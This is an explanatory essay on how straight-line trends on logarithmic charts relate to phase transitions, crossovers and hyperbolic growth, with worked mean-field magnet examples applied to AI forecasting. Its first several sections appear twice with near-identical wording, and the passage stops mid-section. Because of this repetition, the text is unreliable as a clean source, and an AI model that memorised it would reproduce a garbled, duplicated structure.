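# Exponential trends and phase transitions: what a smooth logarithmic plot can hide in AI forecasting

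## What a straight line on a logarithmic plot says

AI forecasters rely on a small set of charts that plot some measure of AI, such as computing power, ability or revenue, against time. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000) instead of adding the same amount, as on an ordinary axis. Many AI series have been close to straight on such charts for years, and forecasters extend the line. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* traces this practice from Gordon Moore's counts of components on a chip, through the stock analyst Mary Meeker's slides on the growth of the internet, to the best-known AI chart today, which comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models.

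A trend can follow a straight line for years while something abrupt happens underneath, because many systems change abruptly even when the thing driving them changes smoothly. Water cools degree by degree and then freezes, and physicists call a sharp collective change like this a phase transition. A straight line shows the growth rate of only the quantity on the vertical axis. How much it leaves open about everything else depends on what exactly the line represents.

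### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time. With y₀ for the starting value, r for the growth rate and t for time,

y(t) = y₀ · e^(rt)

Taking logarithms of both sides of y = y₀eʳᵗ gives ln y = ln y₀ + rt, the equation of a straight line with slope r. Only growth by a constant factor per unit of time appears as a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis. The doubling time, T = ln 2 / r, is the same at every point on the line. Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 1% annual interest grow exponentially and take about 70 years to double.

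*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) fits a line to the performance of 57 machines that first ran between January 2019 and March 2025, each ranking among the world's ten most powerful AI supercomputers at the time. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, so the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 2.5 = 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. The 90% confidence interval, 2.4 to 2.7 times a year, looks narrow on the chart, but over six years the low end compounds to a factor of about 190 and the high end to about 390.

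The growth on this line, roughly 2.5 times a year, combines a 1.6-fold annual increase in the number of chips per machine with a 1.6-fold annual increase in the performance of each chip. The leading chip changed twice over the same period. Pilz and colleagues record that Nvidia's V100 supplied more than 90% of installed performance from 2019 to 2021, the A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 passed half of the total by July 2024. On the website Edge, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil described the same pattern over a longer period as a cascade of S-curves, one for each technology. Each curve flattens as the technology's potential runs out, and the next technology takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. So a straight line is at least compatible with abrupt replacement of the underlying technology. But replacing one product with another is not a phase transition,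 and these examples don't settle the harder cases.

### The other straight line

A second kind of chart looks just like the first and means something different. A power law is a relation of the form

y = a · x^k

and its logarithm is ln y = ln a + k · ln x. It comes out straight only when both axes are logarithmic, on what is called a log-log plot. Doubling x always multiplies y by 2^k, wherever one starts.

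The standard AI example plots a language model's loss, its average prediction error, against the compute used to train it. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces three plots from a 2020 OpenAI paper, which show loss against compute, data and model size. None of them shows time. Progress along a straight line can also require very large increases in compute. If the exponent were −0.05, halving the error would take 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times.

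A third type of chart has a logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis only. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns about charts of this type that plot capability on an ordinary scale against cost on a logarithmic one. A straight upward line on such a chart means that each equal gain in capability costs a fixed multiple of the one before. If the chart instead showed capability over time, with the logarithmic scale on the vertical axis, the same line would mean that the gains were growing by a fixed multiple in each equal period.

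The first two kinds of chart combine simply. Let compute grow exponentially, C = C₀ · e^(gt), and let error fall as a power of compute, E = a · C^(−k). Substituting the first into the second gives

E = a · C₀^(−k) · e^(−kgt)

so error falls exponentially in time, at the rate kg, and its halving time is the doubling time of compute divided by k. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of the largest models grew 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024, which is a doubling every 5.8 months. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, error would halve in a little under ten years, shrinking about 7% a year. (Real loss curves flatten towards a floor, so the calculation applies to the part of the error above it.)

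Any two quantities that change exponentially in time will follow a power law when plotted against each other, whether or not one drives the other. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with cost and production data for 62 technologies. Under a generalised Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, as if producers learned from experience. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two laws forecast about equally well. Their forecasts would differ only if production slowed, in which case Wright's law would predict a slower fall in costs and the generalised Moore's law would not.

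The same ambiguity arises in AI. METR's time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human time that a model completes half the time, grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the horizon is a power of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon. Their argument assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. Two trends over time cannot establish this relation, so they compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in training compute. The log-log relation was roughly straight over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They do not consider this decisive, which seems right for two families,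 but it is a suitable test because it does not rely on both quantities growing over time.

### Why an exponential has no knee

On a linear axis, an exponential looks nearly flat and then rises steeply, and people call the bend the knee of the curve. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* placed the present day around such a knee. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, objected that an exponential has no knee. He drew the same exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7 as he enlarged the scale.

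Stretching the vertical axis by a factor c turns e^(rt) into c · e^(rt), which equals e^(r(t + ln c / r)), the same curve shifted to the left. Each doubling of the magnification therefore moves the bend one doubling time earlier. People usually set the top of the axis near the latest value, so the bend falls near the right-hand edge and seems recent, as the blog post *singularity is near* (2005) pointed out. On a linear chart of a quantity that grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the last two and a half years fill the top nine tenths of the height, whether the chart was drawn in 2021 or 2025.

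In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but he maintained that the same growth can matter more at a larger scale. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, it interested only a few thousand scientists. Three doublings ten years later, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, look identical on a logarithmic plot but mattered far more. I think this distinction is the useful part of the dispute.

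## What a straight line on a logarithmic plot says

Forecasters of artificial intelligence rely on charts that plot some measure of AI, such as computing power, ability or revenue, against time. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000) instead of adding the same amount. Many AI measures have followed a nearly straight line on such charts for years, and forecasters extend that line. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* traces this practice from Gordon Moore's counts of components on a chip, through the stock analyst Mary Meeker's slides on the growth of the internet, to today's best-known AI chart, made by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models.

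A trend can follow a straight line on a logarithmic plot for years while something underneath it changes abruptly. Many systems change abruptly even though the thing that drives them changes smoothly. Water, for example, cools degree by degree and then freezes. Physicists call a sharp collective change of this sort a phase transition. A straight line fixes only the growth rate of the quantity on the vertical axis, and how much it leaves open about everything else depends on exactly what the line represents.

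### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time. With y₀ for the starting value, r for the growth rate and t for time,

y(t) = y₀ · e^(rt)

Taking logarithms of both sides of y = y₀eʳᵗ gives ln y = ln y₀ + rt, the equation of a straight line with slope r. Only growth by a constant factor per unit of time appears as a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis. The doubling time, T = ln 2 / r, is the same at every point on the line. Exponential growth can be slow. Savings that earn 1% interest a year take about 70 years to double.

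AI hardware performance has grown faster. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) fitted a line to 57 AI supercomputers that first ran between January 2019 and March 2025 and ranked among the world's ten most powerful at the time. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, so it doubled every ln 2 / ln 2.5 = 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. The 90% confidence interval, 2.4 to 2.7 times a year, looks negligible on the chart, but over six years the low end compounds to a factor of about 190 and the high end to about 390.

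A straight line on a logarithmic plot is at least compatible with abrupt replacement of the technology behind it. In this one, the number of chips per machine and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, which multiplies to roughly 2.5. Meanwhile, the leading chip changed twice. Nvidia's V100 supplied more than 90% of installed performance from 2019 to 2021, the A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 passed half of the total by July 2024. On the website Edge, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil described the same pattern over a longer period as a cascade of S-curves, one for each technology. Each curve flattens as the technology's potential runs out, and the next technology takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Replacing one product with another is not a phase transition, though, so these examples don't settle the harder cases.

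### The other straight line

A second kind of chart looks just like the first and means something different. A power law is a relation of the form

y = a · x^k

and its logarithm is ln y = ln a + k · ln x. It comes out straight only when both axes are logarithmic, on a log-log plot. Doubling x always multiplies y by 2^k, wherever one starts.

The standard AI example plots a language model's loss, its average prediction error, against the compute used to train it. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces three such plots from a 2020 OpenAI paper, with compute, data and model size, rather than time, on the horizontal axes. Progress along a straight line on these plots can still require very large increases in compute. If the exponent were −0.05, halving the error would take 2^20 times the compute, about a million times as much.

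A third kind of plot has a logarithmic scale only on the horizontal axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns about charts that plot capability against the logarithm of cost. If the capability scale is linear, a rising straight line means that each equal gain costs a fixed multiple of the one before.

The first two kinds of chart combine simply. Let compute grow exponentially, C = C₀ · e^(gt), and let error fall as a power of compute, E = a · C^(−k). Substituting the first into the second gives

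E = a · C₀^(−k) · e^(−kgt)

so error falls exponentially in time, at the rate kg, and its halving time is the doubling time of compute divided by k. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of the largest models grew 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024, which is a doubling every 5.8 months. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, error would halve in a little under ten years, shrinking about 7% a year. (Real loss curves flatten towards a floor, so the calculation applies to the part of the error above it.)

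Two quantities that each change exponentially with time follow a power law when plotted against each other, even if neither drives the other. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with cost and production data for 62 technologies. Under a generalised Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, it falls as a power of cumulative production, as if producers learned from experience. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the two laws forecast about equally well. Their forecasts would diverge only if production slowed, in which case costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's.

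The same ambiguity arises in AI. METR's time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human time that a model completes half the time, grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the horizon is a power of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon. Their argument assumes that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. Two steady trends over time can't establish the link, so they took time out of the analysis by comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in training compute. The log-log relation was roughly straight over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They do not consider this decisive,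 which seems right for only two families.

### Why an exponential has no knee

On a linear axis, an exponential looks nearly flat and then rises steeply, and people call the bend the knee of the curve. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* placed the present day around such a knee. Modis (2006) objected in *The Singularity Myth* that an exponential has no knee. He drew one exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7 as he enlarged the scale.

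Stretching the vertical axis by a factor c turns e^(rt) into c · e^(rt), which equals e^(r(t + ln c / r)), the same curve shifted to the left. Each doubling of the magnification therefore moves the bend one doubling time earlier. Whoever draws the chart usually sets the top of the axis near the latest value, so the bend falls near the right-hand edge and always seems recent, as the blog post *singularity is near* (2005) pointed out. On an ordinary chart of a quantity that grows 2.5 times a year, the last two and a half years fill the top nine tenths of the height, whatever year the chart ends.

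In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argued that the same growth can matter more at a larger scale. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, it interested a few thousand scientists. Three doublings from 10 million nodes, ten years later, look identical on a logarithmic plot but mattered far more. If there is a turning point, it lies in how a network of a given size affects the people around it, which nobody could find by studying the curve.

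Kurzweil was answering *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay by the writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, which shows how easily the two kinds of straight line are confused. Kelly wrote that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a log-log graph, but it bends upwards there. The disputed chart plotted the gap between major events in history against how long ago they happened, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line on such a chart runs towards zero at the present, whatever date is taken as the present. Kurzweil replied that one may extend a straight line only if time is on a linear axis and the technologies behind the trend do not saturate.

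### What the logarithm does to deviations

A doubling takes up the same height anywhere on a logarithmic axis. On a chart 15 centimetres tall that covers six powers of ten, the step from 1 to 2 at the bottom and the step from 500,000 to a million at the top are both 7.5 millimetres high. This makes growth rates easy to compare, but it also makes a very large absolute change near the top look like a small fluctuation.

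The same compression hides the early part of a slowdown. Modis holds that all natural growth is logistic, meaning it follows an S-curve that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. That is a strong claim, but the arithmetic is useful even if only some growth is logistic. A logistic curve lies below its own early exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% low, which is about one millimetre on the chart above. Halfway to the ceiling, its percentage growth rate has already halved, but the curve is only 7.5 millimetres low, and scatter in the data can easily hide that gap.

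A straight line can fit a logarithmic plot well and still hide a large change in slope. In *Pitfalls and Possibilities in the Analysis of Biomass Allocation Patterns in Plants*, a straight log-log line explained 97.2% of the variation between the leaf and root mass of plants, and a curved line explained 97.5%. Yet the slope of the curve fell from 1.05 to 0.63, so when the mass of one organ doubled, the mass of the other increased 2.1-fold at one end of the range and only 1.5-fold at the other end. The rate in Moore's law also changed. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the doubling time for components on a chip went from one year to eighteen months to two years. Ten years of growth gives a factor of 1,024 at the first rate and 32 at the last.

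Readers also struggle with these axes. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents the same death counts on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale and asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more. Their regression implies that about 84% answered correctly from the ordinary scale and 41% from the logarithmic one. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people underestimated future growth less on the logarithmic scale. Their 122 volunteers, whom they briefed on both scales beforehand, saw twenty days of an imaginary epidemic and guessed the count on day 30. The first task required comparing amounts, while the second required carrying a growth rate forward. This difference does not fully explain the conflicting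 results, since Romano and colleagues' logarithmic group also made worse forecasts, though of an epidemic that was by then slowing down.

### What one point stands for

AI charts draw on three kinds of series, and a point means something different in each.

Some trends track the inputs to AI, which include compute, chips, money and electricity. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, each point is one machine on the date it started running, and the growth rate depends on which machines are compared. xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had a little over 50 times the performance of Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the leader in 2019. That is growth of only about 1.9 times a year, against 2.5 for the fitted line, because Summit was well above the trend when the series began. The dataset also covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

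Capability scores are further from anything one can count. A percentage on a test cannot grow exponentially for long because it stops at 100, which is one attraction of measuring the length of tasks instead. For each model, METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and plots the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Witkin explains this method in *Against the METR graph* and criticises the tasks as unrealistic. The estimates can also be very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also describe only benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which the tasks that models manage in real work are much shorter.

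Whether the line bends can depend on which models are plotted. In November 2026 METR reported, after nearly three months of access to Anthropic's internal data, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR thought most useful, so outsiders must take much of this on trust. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), one could still argue from public models alone that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but the unreleased models rule this out.

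Adoption and revenue are the last kind. Each point is a count of users or firms on some date, or a sum of money over some period, often one month's sales multiplied by twelve. The total combines many separate decisions, and people deciding whether to adopt a technology tend to watch what others do, but the plot doesn't show the individual decisions or how they influenced one another. Revenue can double because twice as many customers have signed up or because the same customers are paying twice as much, and the plotted point is the same in both cases.

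## What a phase transition is, and what it is not

A total such as revenue does not show how the decisions behind it influence one another, and this kind of influence produces phase transitions. Physicists describe a system of many interacting units with two quantities. The control parameter is a condition they can adjust from outside, such as temperature or pressure. The order parameter measures what the units do together, and it is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. A phase transition is a change in the collective state at a critical value of the control parameter.

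Water boiling at normal pressure goes through a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps. The order parameter here is the density minus that of the vapour, so it is zero in the vapour. At 100°C the density falls about 1,600-fold, with no stable state in between. Iron goes through a continuous transition at 770°C. Its atoms act as tiny magnets, and its order parameter, magnetisation, measures how far they line up. Magnetisation is zero above 770°C and rises without a jump as the iron cools below that temperature, but its slope changes abruptly there. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, recognises only these two fundamental kinds of transition.

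### The simplest magnet

The simplest model of a magnet dates from 1907. According to *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009), Pierre Weiss proposed it to explain measurements that Pierre Curie had made on iron, nickel and magnetite twelve years earlier. Weiss simplified the problem by letting each atom respond to the average of the others instead of to each neighbour separately, an approach physicists now call mean-field theory.

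Suppose each of a very large number of units has the value +1 or −1, and let m be the average value. If m = 0, half of the units are at +1. If m = 0.2, 60% are, and if m = 1, all of them are.

Now suppose that something pushes a unit towards +1 with strength x. Statistical mechanics gives +1 a weight of e^x and −1 a weight of e^(−x), so the unit's average value is

(e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)) = tanh x

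This function is zero at x = 0 and flattens out towards 1 for a strong push and −1 for a strong push the other way. Let the push come from the other units, so that x = βm, where β is the strength with which each unit follows the majority. (In a magnet, β rises as the temperature falls.) Since the average value of a unit is m itself, m has to satisfy

m = tanh(βm)

An even split, m = 0, always solves this equation, but whether it lasts depends on β. If 60% of a group is at +1 and β = 0.9, each unit then takes the value +1 with probability 58.9%, so the majority shrinks round after round until it is gone. At β = 1.1 the probability is 60.8%, and the majority grows. For small m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so each round multiplies a small imbalance by about β. *Two-particle correlations and the metal-insulator transition* (2021) applies the same stability test to the magnet and finds the critical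 point where this factor equals 1.

So at β = 0.9 the only solution is m = 0. At β = 1.1 a majority grows until m reaches about 0.50, where the flattening of the tanh curve stops it. The corresponding values are 0.86 at β = 1.5 and 0.96 at β = 2. Just above the critical point, replacing tanh x with x − x³/3 gives

m² ≈ 3(β − 1) / β³

and the square root makes the rise very steep. When β is 1% above its critical value, m is already about 0.17.

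The equation is exact when every unit interacts equally with every other, but it can be badly wrong when units respond only to a few neighbours. Kadanoff points out that it predicts alignment in a chain of atoms, although a real chain never aligns above absolute zero, because random disturbances break the chain and each break isolates the two sides from each other. A square grid does have a transition, but the equation predicts the wrong critical strength. With four neighbours per unit, it gives 1/4 per neighbour, while the exact value is about 0.44. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) uses the exact value as a benchmark for grids of AI agents. Forecasting a critical point therefore requires knowing which units influence each other, as well as how strongly.

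### A straight line through the critical point

Now let β grow by 10% a year, starting from 0.9. On a logarithmic axis its plot is a straight line, and nothing about the line changes at β = 1. The alignment that goes with it looks like this:

| Year | Strength β | Alignment m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.84 |

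β reaches 1 a little over a month into the second year. One month after that, m is 0.15; after six months it is 0.37 and after twelve it is 0.50. Someone who had recorded only alignment would have seen zeros for the whole of the first year and no sign of a trend to extend. Someone who had recorded only β would have made an excellent forecast of β and missed the change. Random networks have a critical point of a similar kind, with the number of links in place of β.

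The table assumes that the units respond to one another many times while β barely changes. That assumption is weakest near the critical point. At β = 0.9, an imbalance halves in about seven rounds of responses, but at β = 0.99 it takes 69 rounds. If a round took a month instead of a second, alignment would lag well behind the values in the table, and the change would look more gradual.

### Which way the system settles

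For every β above 1, the equation has two stable solutions of equal size, m and −m. Swapping every +1 with −1 leaves the equation unchanged, so nothing in the rules favours either solution. The system still ends up in one of the two states, which physicists call symmetry breaking. The theory gives the critical point, β = 1, and the amount of alignment, 0.50 at β = 1.1, but not the sign.

Very small influences settle the sign. Kadanoff remarks that a real magnet usually sits in some weak outside field, which tips it one way or the other. To see how weak the field can be, add a constant bias h to the push on every unit:

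m = tanh(βm + h)

This is the form in which *Statistical Physics* (2013), a course for engineering students, gives the equation. Below the critical point and for small values, m ≈ βm + h, so

m ≈ h / (1 − β)

The denominator shrinks towards zero as β approaches 1. A bias of 0.001 produces an alignment of 0.01 at β = 0.9, about 0.08 at β = 0.99 and about 0.14 at β = 1. (The simple formula gives values that are too high in the last two cases because it ignores the flattening of tanh.) A bias that nobody would have noticed a year earlier can decide the outcome. A forecaster who knew β exactly could predict when the change would happen, but could predict its direction no better than chance unless they had also measured every small bias in the system.

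### Jumps and the way back

The magnet as described so far has only a continuous transition, but changing the bias h while β stays above 1 produces jumps. With β held at 1.5 and most units starting at −1, m = −0.86 when there is no bias. As the bias in favour of +1 grows, m rises only to −0.80 at h = 0.1 and −0.65 at h = 0.2. At about h = 0.21 the negative solution disappears, and m jumps to +0.92.

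The location of the jump follows from the equation. Solving for the bias gives

h = artanh(m) − βm

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Starting from the negative solution, h rises with m until the slope, 1/(1 − m²) − β, reaches zero. That happens at m = −√(1 − 1/β), which for β = 1.5 is −0.58, and putting this value back in gives h = 0.21. No negative solution exists for a larger bias.

Lowering the bias back to h = 0 does not reverse the jump. The alignment m is then +0.86, whereas it was −0.86 at the same bias on the way up. The alignment becomes negative again only when h falls below −0.21. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it means that the current values of β and h alone do not determine m.

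Between h = 0 and h = 0.21, both states can persist, but a system at a fixed temperature tends towards the state with the lowest free energy, which is its energy minus its temperature times its disorder (entropy). For any positive bias, that is the positive state. The negative state is metastable, which means that it survives small disturbances but a large enough one pushes the system out of it. Water that stays liquid below 0°C is metastable in the same way. *Chains of Mean Field Models* (2011) follows the magnet's state from stable through metastable to unstable. With unlimited time, the system would switch as soon as h passed zero, which is where *Statistical Physics* places the discontinuity. In practice, the jump can come anywhere between 0 and 0.21, depending on how much time the system has and how much noise disturbs it. This makes the date of a first-order transition harder to forecast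 than the date of a continuous one, even if the control parameter follows a perfect trend.

### What "discontinuous" means for a finite system

Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. Kadanoff explains that all the equilibrium properties of such a system follow from a sum of exponentials, one for each possible arrangement of its units. Each exponential varies smoothly with temperature and field, and a finite sum of smooth positive terms is also smooth and positive. Only an infinite sum can have a break in it. The mean-field equation m = tanh(βm) does not include the number of units, so it would predict a sharp transition even for a group of ten. Kadanoff considers this a serious failure of mean-field theory.

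A finite system has a steep change instead, and the change sharpens as the system grows. Suppose that N units all influence one another equally, with β = 1.5. Over a long enough time the group wanders between its two states, and its average alignment is close to

m₀ · tanh(N · m₀ · h)

where m₀ = 0.86. With 100 units, a bias of about 0.017 brings the average to nine tenths of its full value. With 10,000 units, a bias of 0.00017 is enough. For a piece of iron the bias required is far too small to measure.

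The continuous transition also becomes blurred. At β = 1, the equation gives m = 0, but random fluctuations produce a typical imbalance of about 0.3 in a group of 100, about 0.09 in a group of 10,000, and about 0.03 in a group of a million. A small group therefore appears to start aligning before the critical point.

If you watch a small magnet for long enough, it flips back and forth between its two directions, and its magnetization averages out to zero. A large magnet can flip too, but it stays in one direction for longer than anyone can watch, so in practice its symmetry is broken.

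Even if no real object has a strict discontinuity, a change can still be called discontinuous in two senses. In the loose sense, the change is too steep for the available measurements to resolve, which depends on the instrument and the spacing of the data as much as on the system. In the stricter sense, the change gets steeper as the size of the system increases, approaching a jump. The stricter sense can be tested, but only by comparing several sizes, and a chart that follows one system through time includes at most a few.

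### Exponential growth and S-curves

An exponential has no critical value, just as it has no knee, but a phase transition can still produce exponential growth. At β = 1.1, an imbalance of 0.001 grows by about 10% with each round of responses. It takes 24 rounds to reach 0.01 and about as many again to reach 0.1, after which growth slows and m levels off at 0.50. Plotted against time on a logarithmic axis, m would follow a nearly straight line that later flattens. This growth is smooth. The transition is the change in behavior between β = 0.9, where the same imbalance would have died out, and β = 1.1, where it grows.

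The whole path is an S-curve, which is even easier to mistake for a transition. S-curves also arise when units don't affect one another. The function tanh x is a logistic curve stretched to run from −1 to 1. If outside pressure on a set of independent units grows steadily with time, the share at +1 follows a logistic curve exactly. On a plot that covers enough years, the middle of that curve looks like a sudden switch.

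This curve is hard to tell from the one for coupled units, m₀ · tanh(N · m₀ · h), because both are S-curves with the same shape. Fitting a single curve can't separate them, but comparing groups of different sizes can. The range of bias over which the switch takes place is the same for a hundred independent units as for a million, while for coupled units at β = 1.5 it shrinks a hundredfold whenever the group grows a hundredfold.

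### Growth towards a finite date

Some quantities grow faster than exponentially. If the growth rate per head is itself proportional to the population, the population follows a hyperbola,

N(t) = C / (t_s − t)

and becomes infinite at the date t_s. The doubling time is always half of the time that remains. With 66 years to go, the next doubling takes 33 years and the one after it takes 16.5. On a logarithmic axis the curve bends upwards, unlike an exponential, though over a short stretch the bend can be hard to see.

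*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives such a date from weak positive feedback. Let y be the population, τ the time scale of its growth and K the strength of the feedback, so that

dy/dt = (y + K·y²) / τ

When K = 0, the equation gives ordinary exponential growth. When K is above zero, y becomes infinite at a time τ · ln(1 + 1/(K·y₀)) after the start, where y₀ is the starting population. If K·y₀ is 0.01, this time is 4.6 times τ. But the equation holds only while K·y is much smaller than 1, so it stops being valid before then.

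The best-known forecast of this type is of world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the curve did better than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* later put the date at 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, used data up to 2023 and found that the hyperbola describes growth only from about 1700. His extrapolated date is 2030.

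The end of this growth lacks most of what defines a phase transition, though Johansen and Sornette come close to calling it one. They take the infinite value as the sign of an abrupt change to a new regime. The growth rate had already peaked in 1970, some 80 years before their date, which they attribute to finite-size effects and friction, much as the critical point is blurred in a small magnet. But a magnet has a control parameter with a critical value, both known from theory, and its order parameter stays finite throughout. The population hyperbola has only a date, at which the plotted quantity itself becomes infinite. Since that is impossible, the fit shows that the growth law must fail before t_s, but not that it will fail suddenly. In this case the birth rate fell over decades to slightly under half of its 1960 level.

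### Crossovers

A crossover is a fast but smooth change with no critical point. Any steady bias turns the magnet's phase transition into a crossover. With a bias of h = 0.05, alignment is 0.35 at β = 0.9, 0.50 at β = 1 and 0.63 at β = 1.1. Without the bias, alignment at the same three values of β is 0, 0 and 0.50. The bias removes the critical point, and adding more units would not bring it back.

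The difference is hard to see in a single curve, as the early universe illustrates. Protons and neutrons consist of quarks held together by the strong nuclear force. At about two trillion degrees they dissolve into a plasma of free quarks and gluons (the particles that carry the force), and the young universe went through the reverse change as it cooled. In *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model*, Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2008) simulated this change to find out whether it was a true transition. They measured a susceptibility, which is how strongly the system responds to a small change, in this case in the mass of the lightest quarks. The susceptibility has a pronounced peak near the temperature of the change, which on its own looks like good evidence for a transition.

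They then varied the volume. In a first-order transition, the height of the peak grows in proportion to the volume, and in a continuous one it grows as a power of the volume. In a crossover, it stays the same once the volume is large. Their largest simulated volume was eight times the smallest, so a first-order transition would have made the peak eight times as high, but the peak did not grow. A simulation divides space into a grid, and earlier work had shown that a coarse grid can change which kind of transition appears. They therefore repeated the comparison over a fivefold range of volumes, extrapolating the results to an infinitely fine grid. In a true transition, the inverse of the peak height goes to zero at infinite volume. They obtained 22 ± 2 in their units, eleven standard deviations from zero.

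When *Lattice QCD* (2014) applies the same test to a version of the theory without quarks, the peak does grow in proportion to the volume. A second sign of a crossover is that it has no single location. *The QCD phase diagram for external magnetic fields* (2011) notes that the temperature of the change depends on which quantity is measured, whereas at a true critical point all the quantities would give the same temperature in a large enough system.

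A large difference between before and after is not evidence that the change between them was sharp. Kadanoff argues that wherever a material behaves in qualitatively different ways in two regions, a phase transition must lie between them. This rule is safe when some order parameter is exactly zero on one side and non-zero on the other, but it is too strong if "different" has its everyday sense. Protons and a quark plasma seem very different, yet the path between them is smooth. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, lists glasses among several other materials that acquire new properties through a crossover. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, likewise hold that a system can come to need a new kind of description without any abrupt change.

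### Lines drawn on a smooth scale

People also set thresholds for convenience. A weather service may call a day hot above 30°C, but the air does not change abruptly at that temperature. One can distinguish such a threshold from a critical point by moving it slightly and checking whether anything besides the label depends on its position.

Water has a real transition between liquid and gas only below a certain pressure. At normal pressure, it boils at a definite temperature and its density drops abruptly. At higher pressures, the boiling point rises and the drop in density gets smaller, until the drop disappears at the critical point, 374°C and 218 atmospheres. Beyond that point, density varies smoothly with temperature and pressure, and any boundary between "liquid" and "gas" is a convention.

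Water can even turn from liquid to gas without a jump in density, by going around the critical point. If cold water is compressed to 300 atmospheres, heated to 400°C, brought down to one atmosphere and then cooled to 150°C, it becomes ordinary steam, and its density changes smoothly throughout. McKenzie concludes from this route that liquid and gas differ only in degree, even though density jumps at the boiling point. A discontinuity therefore doesn't prove that the two sides differ in kind, and whether one occurs at all depends on the path the water takes through temperature and pressure.

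## How a smooth trend can run through a sharp change

Whether a chart shows a phase transition depends on which quantity it plots and how closely spaced the points are. In the magnet model, a chart of β stayed straight through the critical point, while a monthly chart of alignment would have shown the change almost at once.

### Plotting the input

Suppose a network has a million nodes, which could be people or computers, and links are added between randomly chosen pairs. The number of links doubles every year, from 125,000 to 1,000,000 in three years, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis. But the links also join nodes into clusters, in which every node can reach every other, and these clusters do not grow steadily.

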